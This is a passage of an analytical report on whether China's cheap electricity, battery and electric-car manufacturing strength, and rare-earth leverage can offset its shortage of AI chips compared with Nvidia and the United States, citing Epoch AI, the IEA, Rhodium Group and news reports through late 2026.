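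Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950, the 950DT, which probably uses about as much power or slightly more. Over five years, cheaper electricity would save a little over $2,000 per chip, enough to buy one more chip for every nine. This saving is useful but small compared with the sevenfold gap in compute, and it helps only if more chips are available to buy. Even at the eastern price, electricity would make up only about 16% of the combined cost of chip and power, well below the 35% that Baidu's finance chief gave for inference. He may have been assuming cheaper chips or more expensive electricity.

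The comparison with the United States is less favourable. The Daily Star cites a Bank of America estimate that industrial electricity is 30% cheaper in China. But if Chinese chips need 2.5 times as much electricity per calculation, the electricity bill for the same amount of computing is 75% higher (2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75). Chinese power would have to be 60% cheaper for the bills to match.

In September 2025 Beijing banned Chinese technology companies from buying certain Nvidia chips, and several complained to regulators that domestic chips were raising their electricity costs, according to a summary by the consultancy Trivium China (2025). Local governments responded with subsidies that cut the power bills of some of the largest data centres by up to half, provided they use domestic chips. Beijing also barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money (Semafor, *China slashes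 big data centers’ electric bills*, 2025). With the full subsidy, the Chinese bill falls to about 88% of the American one, so cheap power and public money together can offset the chips' inefficiency, at least on the electricity bill.

The chips themselves are a bigger expense. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and does 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as an Ascend 950. Matching it would take nearly seven Huawei chips, which would cost about $135,000. For tasks that depend on how fast a chip can read its memory, two Huawei chips would be enough, and they would cost the same as one B300.

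### Why more power doesn't mean more compute

A country's AI compute can't exceed what its chips can do, and it can't exceed what its electricity can run. The lower of these two limits is the one that counts:

compute = the smaller of (chips × compute per chip) and (power ÷ power per unit of compute)

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) describes this as a 25-fold gap. According to Epoch AI, Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI chip production, which would make the Chinese total about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

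The power plants China built in 2025 can deliver about 116 gigawatts on average. At Horinger's efficiency, and with 30% added for cooling, that is enough to run more than 40 million H100-equivalents. If every chip were as inefficient as those planned for the next building, the same power would still run about 25 million. One year's new power plants could therefore run at least 28 times as much compute as Huawei produces in a year. All of Huawei's chips for 2026 need only about three gigawatts, so building more power plants would not relieve the chip shortage.

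The United States is much closer than China to being limited by electricity. If all of Nvidia's 2026 chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, they would need about 25 gigawatts, almost twice the average output of the plants that the United States added in 2025. The actual American need is smaller, because Nvidia sells its chips all over the world and the newest are more efficient. But an extra gigawatt would still be worth far more in the United States than in China.

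In August 2026 the Chinese green-technology company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of two gigawatts. According to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), Envision calls it the world's largest AI data centre by the amount of text it can produce. At Horinger's efficiency, using all two gigawatts would take chips with the computing power of about 730,000 Nvidia H100s, more than four-fifths of what Huawei will make this year.

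### Why Huawei can't make more chips

Memory is currently the tightest limit. An AI chip needs memory that can supply data as fast as the processor uses it. The best kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. South Korean and American companies dominate its production, and the United States has restricted sales to China since the end of 2024. Chinese firms bought more than ten million stacks before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

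It estimates that half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use slower memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The remaining 320,000 are the better Ascend 950s, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Manufacturing is the other limit. US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can fit 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the density TSMC achieves on Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei can compensate by putting more silicon into each chip, but larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, and complicated packages are more likely to fail in assembly.

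As Huawei's memory shortage eases, its chips' lower compute per gigabyte will matter more. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding fast, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to nine-fold. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in total compute of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, so Huawei would only halve the gap even if China's memory industry improved greatly.

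### Why wider use of AI also needs chips

Faster diffusion would not get China around this limit, because inference needs chips too. To give an idea of the number needed, the Sugon 8000 cluster in Zhengzhou has 100,000 chips, made in China and designed by Hygon and other Chinese companies. Sugon announced the cluster's completion in July 2026 (*曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代*, 2026).

The cluster could meet 5% to 10% of China's demand for tokens "if given over entirely to inference", according to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write. Li gives no source for the figure, and the cluster also does scientific work, such as simulating proteins and turbulence, so it won't be used only for inference.

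If the figure is right, China would need 10 to 20 such clusters, or one to two million chips, to meet its current demand. Huawei's entire output for 2026 is in the middle of that range. If the chips use as much power as Huawei's, together they would need two to four gigawatts, at most about a third of 1% of China's electricity. China could easily supply the power to double its use of AI, but it would also need another one to two million chips, unless the models or the software became more efficient.

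Chip shortages already occur. On 8 July 2026, demand for a new Tencent model in its WorkBuddy app rose so quickly that at one point more than half of requests had to queue, according to a news item published with the Sugon announcement. Tencent ended the queue by finding more chips, so the shortage was temporary, but better access to electricity would not have helped.

Inference also depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China is short of. A model first processes the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch large parts of the model from memory again. Huawei has designed a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory for the first stage and the 950DT, which has HBM, for the second.

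TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 chips of the second kind at a new data centre. That would be half of the 320,000 Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and it would give DeepSeek about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the same as Horinger has today.

### East Data, West Computing

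Beijing has been trying to use western China's energy for computing since February 2022, when it launched the "East Data, West Computing" programme. ICDS's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025) explains that most of China's data comes from the rich cities of the east, while the west has cheap renewable power and a cooler climate. The plan was to move energy-intensive work that isn't urgent, such as training, to western data centres and keep work that needs an instant response near its users.

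The Strategist reports that some data centres in western China use only 20% to 30% of their capacity, against an official target of more than 60%. Many opened in places without enough fibre-optic cable, skilled staff or local customers. Provinces, including some outside the programme, competed to attract them with subsidies, tax breaks and low rent. Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Beijing has since ruled out new large data centres in cities where existing ones use less than 50% of their capacity.

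China has idle data centres despite its shortage of AI chips because many of these sites contain ordinary servers, or a mixture of chips that don't work well together. Their spare capacity is mainly in buildings and power. Where good AI chips stand idle, better management would help offset the shortage. Raising their use from 25% to 60% would yield 2.4 times as much computing without any new chips, a far larger gain than cheap electricity can provide.

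The Strategist reads the power subsidies of 2025 as further evidence of weak demand. A more direct explanation is that the companies had complained about how much power domestic chips use, though both explanations could be true.

The programme is now also meant to use surplus renewable electricity. Damien Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, compares the new five-year energy plan, released in June 2026, with the previous one. The old plan treated data centres as infrastructure to build, while the new one treats computing as a source of demand for wind and solar farms that can't sell all their output. The largest data-centre clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where curtailment is among the highest in the country.

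So far it has not been a very big customer. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American cloud companies outspend the four largest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. He suggests that Chinese companies spend less because they can use state-backed data centres. The shortage of advanced chips is probably another reason, because chips are the most expensive part of a data centre.

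### When electricity would become decisive

The main condition is a very large increase in chip supply. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China's production of HBM grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei might then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 14 to 20 times as many as this year. Running those chips at Horinger's efficiency would take 33 to 49 gigawatts. China's entire electricity generation grew by an average of 56 gigawatts in 2025, so it could probably absorb that much new demand every year, which a country that struggled to build power plants could not.

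SMIC might be able to respond faster than the memory makers. SemiAnalysis pointed out in 2025 that SMIC gave only a small part of its capacity to Ascend chips, because phone processors, which are smaller, were more profitable, and that this could change quickly. But more processors would not help much without the memory to go with them.

The official forecasts for data centres seem to assume a big increase in chip supply. Li reports a projection that data centres will use about 800 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 170 in 2025. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects 479, and Rystad's forecast was only 289. If the official increase of 630 terawatt-hours went entirely to AI chips, it could run close to 40 million H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency. China will have nowhere near that many by 2030 unless its chip output rises even faster than in Epoch AI's optimistic case or it imports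 chips on a huge scale. If neither happens, either much of the electricity would have to go to ordinary servers or the projection is too high.

Imports could let China use its surplus power for AI sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China could power them without much difficulty, so American concessions on chip exports would make its power surplus more valuable.

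Even then, China would not necessarily catch up. Huawei's output in the optimistic case for 2030 is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Electricity would be decisive only if the United States also had large numbers of chips that it could not power. Li argues that power is the tightest constraint on the United States. That may become true, but at present the chip shortage constrains China much more than power constrains the United States.

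The American power shortage may also ease as chips become more efficient. Nvidia could produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s in 2028. Powering them at Colossus 2's efficiency would take about 110 gigawatts, which would be extremely hard to find. If Nvidia's claim about Rubin's efficiency is accurate, they would need about 20 gigawatts.

After 2030 the outlook is less clear. Huawei plans to stack processors on top of one another to get around the limits of SMIC's machines, starting with phone chips and reaching the Ascend line in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips two years earlier, using a more advanced process. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 but may eventually. China has overtaken established foreign producers before, most recently in electric cars and batteries.

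## Electric cars and batteries: how China took the lead in industries it entered late

In 2025 China made nearly 75% of the world's electric cars (counting plug-in hybrids) and over 80% of its battery cells, according to the International Energy Agency's annual *Global EV Outlook 2026*. China invented neither the electric car nor the lithium-ion battery, which Sony first sold in 1991, and American, European and Japanese companies had decades more experience of building cars. Electric cars are the nearest thing to a precedent for the claim that China can trail in AI models and still get more out of AI, because China also started behind in electric cars and took the lead through production.

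Chinese companies make 60% of the electric cars sold worldwide, a smaller share than Chinese factories do, partly because Tesla and other foreign firms also build cars in China. Most of the electric cars built in China are sold there. Electric models made up nearly 55% of new car sales in China in 2025, compared with 28% in Europe and just under 10% in the United States.

### Subsidies, rules and rival cities

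CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024) estimates that the Chinese government spent $230.9 billion on electric vehicles between 2009 and 2023. Most of it went to buyers, through rebates and an exemption from the 10% sales tax. The rest paid for charging points, research and vehicles for public fleets. The total is rough. China's tax authority puts the cost of the exemption much lower, which would cut the figure for 2023 from $45.3 billion to $22.9 billion. But the estimate also leaves out cheap loans and land, and aid to battery makers. CATL, the largest battery maker, received $809 million in 2023.

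China's support per electric vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023, less than the $7,500 credit that American buyers of qualifying cars could claim at the time. Beijing ended its rebate at the start of 2023, and sales kept growing.

Beijing also used a credit system to push carmakers to raise the electric share of their output. Drivers could get a number plate more easily for an electric car than for a petrol one. In 2016 Beijing limited its purchase subsidies to cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers, chiefly CATL and BYD.

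Cities and provinces competed to have a carmaker of their own. In 2020 Hefei, in eastern China, paid 5 billion yuan for 17% of the core business of NIO, a start-up close to bankruptcy. The city sold most of the stake in 2022. Hefei also has the battery maker Gotion and an older carmaker, JAC, whose plant NIO later took over. Shanghai gave Tesla a low tax rate. By 2021 China had as many as 300 producers of electric vehicles, according to Mazzocco's testimony to a US congressional commission, *China's Electric Vehicle Industry's Internationalization* (2023).

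With that many customers, suppliers of cells, motors and castings could grow large, and a newcomer could buy most of what it needed nearby. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first car in March 2024, soon after news broke that Apple was shelving its own. In 2025 companies with no conventional models took almost 30% of China's electric truck market. Xing, Liu and Zhang attribute China's success to the combination of state support and fierce competition, and think neither alone explains it.

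The timing was also lucky. Mazzocco points out that many established carmakers dismissed electric cars until recently. Electric cars have no combustion engine, so foreign firms' engine patents and experience lost much of their value. Since the mid-1990s, China had tried to acquire that experience by requiring foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with Chinese ones, but independent private firms such as BYD and Geely led the recent advance.

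### Why batteries became cheaper

The average price of a battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher, who heads transport research at the consultancy BloombergNEF. In China it was $84.

*Drive Down the Cost*, by the economists Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, estimates how much of the fall came from "learning by doing", the savings a firm makes as it gains experience. A firm that has made more batteries wastes less material, makes fewer defective ones and runs its machines better. The economists used data on car sales, prices and battery suppliers in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, and inferred each supplier's costs from car prices. Sudden policy changes, such as China's 2016 rule, gave some firms a burst of orders that others didn't get, which helped the economists separate the effect of experience from general progress in the technology.

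Each time a firm doubled the total number of batteries it had ever made, its costs fell by 9.2%:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × 0.908ⁿ

Ten doublings of experience, or about a thousandfold increase, would cut costs by 62%. A firm with four times its rival's experience would have about 18% lower costs, all else being equal. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, attributes 42% of the total fall in costs over the period to learning and another 34% to industry-wide technical advances. The rest came from changes in battery chemistry, cheaper materials and economies of scale.

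Learning also made the subsidies much more effective. In the economists' model, consumer subsidies alone would have raised electric car sales by 28%, and learning alone by 95%. Together they raised sales by 204%, because every extra car sold made later ones cheaper. This helps explain how subsidies for buyers in China led to cheap cars in Brazil or Thailand. Exported cars get no Chinese rebate, but they cost less to make because their makers gained experience from subsidized sales in China.

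The 2016 battery rule at first raised prices for Chinese drivers, because Chinese suppliers had higher costs than Japanese and South Korean ones. Foreign economies lost an estimated $7.6 billion. But the protected firms learned quickly, and the share of electric models outside China that used Chinese batteries rose from almost nothing in 2016 to 11% in 2020. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the same rule would have left China worse off if it had come five years later, when Chinese firms had less left to learn.

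In 2026 a battery pack cost $88 per kilowatt-hour in China, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America, according to BloombergNEF's latest survey, cited in Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. At those prices, a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery costs about $3,400 less in China than in North America, partly because of tariffs. The world average pack price rose by 5% after inflation, only the second increase since 2010, largely because of demand for batteries that store power for grids and data centres. A whole electric car costs about 35% less to produce in China than in advanced economies, according to the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026).

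### Overcapacity and the price war

China's method brings companies into an industry much more easily than it gets them out. A city that owns part of a carmaker doesn't want that carmaker to be the one that closes. In 2024 China still had about 200 producers of electric vehicles, few of them profitable, and in 2023 its battery factories used less than 40% of their capacity. Chinese officials call the result "involution", meaning that too many firms compete by cutting prices until few make money.

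Carmakers' profit margin fell from 4.3% in 2024 to 3.3% in the first three quarters of 2026. In September it was 1.4%, the lowest monthly figure on record, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China's Auto Industry Amid Price Wars* (2026). The head of the China Passenger Car Association mainly blames price wars, but also weak demand and more expensive metals and chips.

Chinese carmakers have exported much of the surplus. Car sales within China fell by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, but production fell by only about 6%, because exports rose by 65% and exports of electric cars more than doubled. Some of these exported cars remain unsold. Over 18 months, Chinese factories exported a million more electric cars than were registered as sold abroad, a gap the IEA thinks is too large for shipping times to explain.

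The United States announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars in May 2024, and the European Commission followed a month later with provisional duties of 17.4% to 38.1%. The EU still imported more than 900,000 electric cars in 2025, almost 60% of them from China. Growth has been faster outside Europe and the United States, where imports from China made up 55% of electric car sales in 2025, up from less than 5% five years earlier.

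Beijing is now campaigning against involution. In September 2026 three regulators told carmakers to avoid sharp price swings as they expand abroad (Yu, 2026, *Beijing Tells Carmakers to Curb Price Wars, Strengthen Overseas Compliance*). The state has also begun to tax batteries after years of subsidizing their purchase. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (Lu, 2026) reports that lithium-ion batteries have carried a 2% consumption tax since September, that the rate will rise to 4% next year, and that tax rebates on battery exports will end in January 2027.

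These measures probably won't remove much capacity. Between 2016 and 2018 Beijing gave each province quotas for closing factories in industries with too many plants, but it has largely stopped using them, according to Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*. In petrochemicals, the current campaign targets plants more than 20 years old, which make up only about 5% of China's capacity for polypropylene, a common plastic.

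Overcapacity lowers profits, but it also means China could raise production quickly, which would be valuable in a war or if demand for robots suddenly rose. Firms earning 3% have little left to spend on research or AI, and Rhodium Group already sees research spending growing more slowly in key sectors.

### China's share of world manufacturing

Electric vehicles were one of ten sectors in Made in China 2025, a plan Beijing launched in 2015 to catch up in advanced manufacturing. In 2019 China spent more than 1.7% of its GDP on industrial policy, over four times the American level, according to CSIS's *Measuring China’s Manufacturing Might*. Besides subsidising final products, Beijing now supports thousands of small suppliers of parts and materials, and steers bank loans and state investment funds towards industries it considers strategic. Support rarely ends when a firm succeeds. The train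 maker CRRC, for example, leads its industry but is still the seventh-largest recipient of direct subsidies among listed companies.

The size of China's lead in manufacturing depends on which industries are counted. In a 2024 column quoted by Geopolitical Economy Report, the economist Richard Baldwin put China's share of world manufacturing at 29% and the American share at 16%. *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, finds a much smaller gap in ten advanced industries. All the figures below measure value added, the value of a factory's output minus the cost of the parts and materials it bought. Baldwin's figures are in the first row.

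| Share of world value added | Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 2020 | 29% | 16% |
| Ten advanced industries | 2022 | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Nine advanced industries, without IT services | 2022 | about 29% | about 19% |
| Motor vehicles only | 2022 | 25.3% | 13.8% |

The gap in the second row is small because ITIF's ten industries include IT and information services (software and internet companies, for example), which most people wouldn't call manufacturing. That industry makes up 32% of American output in the index and 7% of Chinese output. Without it, China's lead grows from under three percentage points to about ten.

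China's share is larger, about 35%, when measured by gross output, the value of everything factories sell. This measure counts a battery cell twice, once when the cell maker sells it and again as part of the finished car. That raises the share of a country like China, whose factories buy so many of their parts from one another.

Low prices also make China's market share smaller by value than by volume. If China made 80% of the world's batteries and sold them at $88 while everyone else charged $140, its share by value would be only about 72%. *China's Phantom Deindustrialisation* (Baldwin, 2026) finds that Chinese manufactured goods became 46% cheaper relative to the rest of the economy's output between 2005 and 2025. As a result, manufacturing's share of Chinese GDP fell even though real output rose more than sixfold. Rhodium Group estimates that for many products China's gains in market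 share are about twice as large by volume as by value. Value is the better measure of export income, but volume is more useful for judging how many drones or robots a country could build.

China's lead in manufacturing is large but has stopped growing, at least by value, according to the newest figures. Baldwin (2025), in *Is China Still the World’s Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?*, found that China's share of world output fell by almost one percentage point between 2020 and 2022, while the United States' share rose by nearly half a point. China still made more than the next eight countries together. In 2023 its share by value added was 28%, according to CSIS. Baldwin's and ITIF's data end in 2022, before most of the surge in Chinese electric car production, so China's current share of vehicles is probably higher than the table shows.

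### From cars to drones and robots

An electric car, a drone and a humanoid robot all work in much the same way. A lithium-ion battery supplies direct current, and power electronics switch that current on and off thousands of times a second to control the motors. A car needs one or two large motors, a typical small drone has four, and a humanoid robot has dozens, roughly one for each joint. The motors contain strong permanent magnets, which are usually made with rare earths, and China also dominates the supply of those.

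China could make the batteries for a very large number of robots with a small share of its battery output. If a humanoid robot carries two kilowatt-hours and a car carries 60, a million robots need as much battery capacity as about 33,000 cars, and China builds about 45,000 electric cars a day.

For the same reason, cheap batteries save a robot maker only about $114 per robot at the difference between Chinese and North American prices. China's cheapest cells, which use lithium iron phosphate, also store less energy per kilogram, a disadvantage in a machine that has to fly or walk. Robot makers probably benefit more from the electric car industry's suppliers and engineers. A company designing a new joint can have motors, gears and circuit boards made by firms that already supply carmakers, test the result and order a changed version soon afterwards. Each round takes longer where suppliers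 are far away or have no experience of making such parts in large numbers.

Drones are the clearest case of these strengths carrying over. DJI, a Shenzhen company, dominates the world market for small civilian drones, and the government is trying to enlarge that market as it once did for electric cars. Under the name "low-altitude economy", it encourages farms, delivery companies and rescue services to find uses for drones. Local governments issue bonds to pay for the infrastructure, and cities such as Suzhou subsidize companies that run drone deliveries.

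Many parts of a civilian drone would also work in a military one, so the civilian drone industry may be China's most direct way to turn manufacturing into military power. Drones also depend less on scarce AI chips than chatbots do. A drone or car can steer itself with a small processor on board, and China can make many of these processors itself. Once developers have trained the software in a data centre, they can copy it onto any number of machines.

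Cars already carry Chinese AI, and more than 20 Chinese carmakers have announced plans to build in large models such as DeepSeek's, mostly for voice control, navigation and similar features. Rhodium Group suggests that China could export AI inside cars, phones and appliances even if other countries restrict its AI software. That would help Chinese AI spread, at least for features that don't rely on a data centre.

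### Where the same methods worked slowly

China gave hydrogen cars incentives similar to those for electric cars, and for just as long, but they had no comparable commercial breakthrough. Mazzocco concludes that the experience with electric cars will be hard to repeat. She doubts in particular that it applies directly to AI, advanced computing or biotechnology, where the state can't create a mass consumer market so easily.

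China has also found airliners difficult. Its C919, the country's first modern rival to the main Boeing and Airbus models, still relies heavily on parts from the United States and other countries. In 2022 the United States led the world in the ITIF index category that includes aircraft, with 38.5% of output. Boeing and Airbus together deliver fewer than 2,000 airliners a year, while the world makes 22 million electric cars. A new airliner manufacturer therefore has few chances to learn from production, and it must satisfy safety regulators before it can sell any aircraft. No new technology has made the older firms' experience obsolete, as electric motors did in cars.

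The Chinese government made semiconductors a national priority in the 1950s, but the country's chipmakers still depend on imported machines. In principle, chips suit the Chinese method better than airliners do, because manufacturers make them in large numbers and learn from every batch. Beijing is also repeating its 2016 battery policy by banning foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. The ban guarantees customers for Huawei and other domestic suppliers, as do American export controls.

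But Chinese battery makers could buy good machinery and materials from Japan and South Korea while they learned, and they were free to build the most advanced batteries they could. Export controls keep SMIC and Huawei from doing the same. Their foreign rivals are also improving quickly, unlike the carmakers that ignored electric cars. A protected market gives Chinese chip firms practice with the tools they have, but it will help them much more if China also learns to make the tools they can't buy.

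Unlike a chip or a battery, a finished AI model can be copied for almost nothing, so a company learns little about cutting costs by making more copies. Chinese AI developers have still undercut foreign prices by as much as 90% to 97%, repeating one part of the pattern in electric cars and batteries. Only four Chinese companies have products among the 100 AI applications with the highest recurring revenue, and they earn 1.2% of the total. Robots are much more like electric cars, because suppliers can make their parts by the million and no foreign company has decades of experience making humanoid robots at scale.

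## The rare-earth export controls of 2025

China makes nearly all of the world's strongest magnets, and in April 2025 it began to require export licences for many of them. Within two months, car factories abroad were stopping for lack of parts. This power over foreign factories might get China more AI chips, which its cheap electricity and batteries can't do, because the United States may sell chips if it needs magnets badly enough. Members of the Trump administration have said that the United States agreed to such a trade.

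### Why China controls the supply

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China mined about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the strongest permanent magnets. A new mine elsewhere may therefore do little to reduce dependence on China. Mountain Pass in California, the only large American rare-earth mine, sent most of its output to China for processing until 2025.

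Refining is hard because rare-earth atoms differ only slightly in size and react in almost the same way. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes it with an organic liquid that takes up one element a little more readily than its neighbour. If each round improves the ratio between two elements by a factor of 1.5, then:

ratio after n rounds = starting ratio × 1.5ⁿ

About 17 rounds would turn an equal mixture into one that is 99.9% pure. A real plant has to separate many elements and recover nearly all of each, so it needs hundreds of tanks and staff who can keep them in balance. China has decades of practice, and in 2023 it banned exports of its separation technology.

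The strongest magnets consist mainly of neodymium, iron and boron. They let engineers build small, light motors, but they weaken when hot. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium prevents this. Those two metals come mostly from clays in southern China and Myanmar, so a neodymium-rich mine such as Mountain Pass doesn't replace that supply. An electric car contains a kilogram or two of magnets, worth less than 1% of its price, but the factory can't finish the car without them.

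Chipmakers need rare earths too. The machines that print circuits on silicon use motors with rare-earth magnets to position each wafer, and yttrium compounds protect the inside of the machines that etch the wafers.

### From licences to a truce

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. The rule also covered magnets that contain them. Officials were slow to grant licences, and in May China exported about 1,200 tonnes of magnets, a quarter of the usual monthly amount. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week, and European parts makers stopped some production lines.

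The United States retaliated by restricting sales of jet engines, ethane and chip-design software, according to CSIS's *London Calling*. Trump and Xi Jinping spoke on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London the following week. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said magnets were still arriving more slowly than China had agreed (Fortune, 2025). By early July the United States had lifted its restrictions on design software, and Chinese magnet exports recovered over the summer.

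In October China announced much wider controls, adding five more rare earths, some processing equipment, and some battery and graphite materials, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The controls also applied to goods made outside China, as American chip controls have long done. A foreign company would have needed China's permission to export a product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. Chinese officials would have reviewed rare-earth sales for making the most advanced chips case by case, giving Beijing some control over the worldwide supply of AI chips. China was probably responding to an American rule, issued ten days earlier, that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

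Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but he and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October. According to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), the main terms were that the United States would lower tariffs and China, in return, would act on fentanyl ingredients, buy soybeans and pause its rare-earth controls. Washington also suspended its ownership rule for a year. China's pause covered only the October controls, so exporters still need licences for the seven elements listed in April.

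No lasting agreement had replaced the one-year truce when it was due to end in November 2026. China extended its pause on the new rare-earth controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, in a statement that gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended, to 27 January, its suspension of an older ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons makers use. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that the ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

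Even during the truce, rare-earth shipments have stayed far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to the Reuters article *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026). In the article, Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said China now keeps its promises "step by step" instead of all at once. Licensing suits that approach because officials can tighten supply again without announcing a new policy.

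### Whether China got chips for magnets

On 9 April 2025, days after the first rare-earth controls, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the chip to satisfy earlier export controls. The H20 is only about 15% as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, but its fast memory makes it useful for inference. On 14 July Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would get licences.

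The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal by saying, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). A week later he said the United States had offered to remove the H20 controls if China loosened its restrictions on magnets, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Bessent called the H20 ban a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in two rounds of talks.

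Taken at face value, these statements describe a trade of chips for magnets. But Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) recounts that Bessent had denied to Congress in June that there was any "quid pro quo". The government had originally told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the restriction would last indefinitely. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that officials first described the ban as a bargaining tool only after they had reversed it. They had an obvious reason to do so, since it made the concession look planned.

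Washington also had other motives for the reversal. Nvidia expected the ban to cost it $15 billion in revenue, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump four days before the reversal. Bessent argued that Huawei already had an equivalent chip, so a ban would only hurt Nvidia. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August the government also asked for 15% of the revenue from these sales, according to Caixin Global (2026). Fortune (2025) concluded that Chinese pressure "likely played a role", and Rhodium Group attributes the reversal to both that pressure and Nvidia's lobbying. Nobody can show that Washington would have kept the ban if magnets had been plentiful.

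The case of the design software is clearer. Washington restricted it in response to the rare-earth controls and lifted the restrictions after the London talks, apparently as part of the deal, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table*. But China could freely buy both the software and the H20 before the trade war, so its leverage in mid-2025 at most restored access it had just lost.

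The H200 would have been a real gain for China, because it does more than six times as much arithmetic as the H20 and earlier controls had kept it out of the country. On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after the truce, Trump wrote that he had told Xi the United States would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25% of the proceeds, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. In January the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse such exports and began reviewing them case by case. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that exporters must identify certain foreign customers who would use the chips remotely.

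The timing, and the fact that Trump told Xi directly, suggest that diplomacy played a part. But the published terms of the truce don't mention the H200, and the administration again gave a commercial reason, that American competition would weaken Huawei. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said "We did not talk about chip export controls", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). But Tom's Hardware reported that Trump said H200 purchases had come up and that "something could happen". Both statements could be true if the leaders discussed Chinese purchases but not American rules.

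China barely took up the US offer of H200 chips. Within a week, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Government, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). By May the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none (TechRepublic, *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*). Lutnick said Beijing was blocking the purchases to keep investment in its own chip industry (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In November Nvidia assumed no data-centre chip sales to China when it forecast its next quarter's revenue (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

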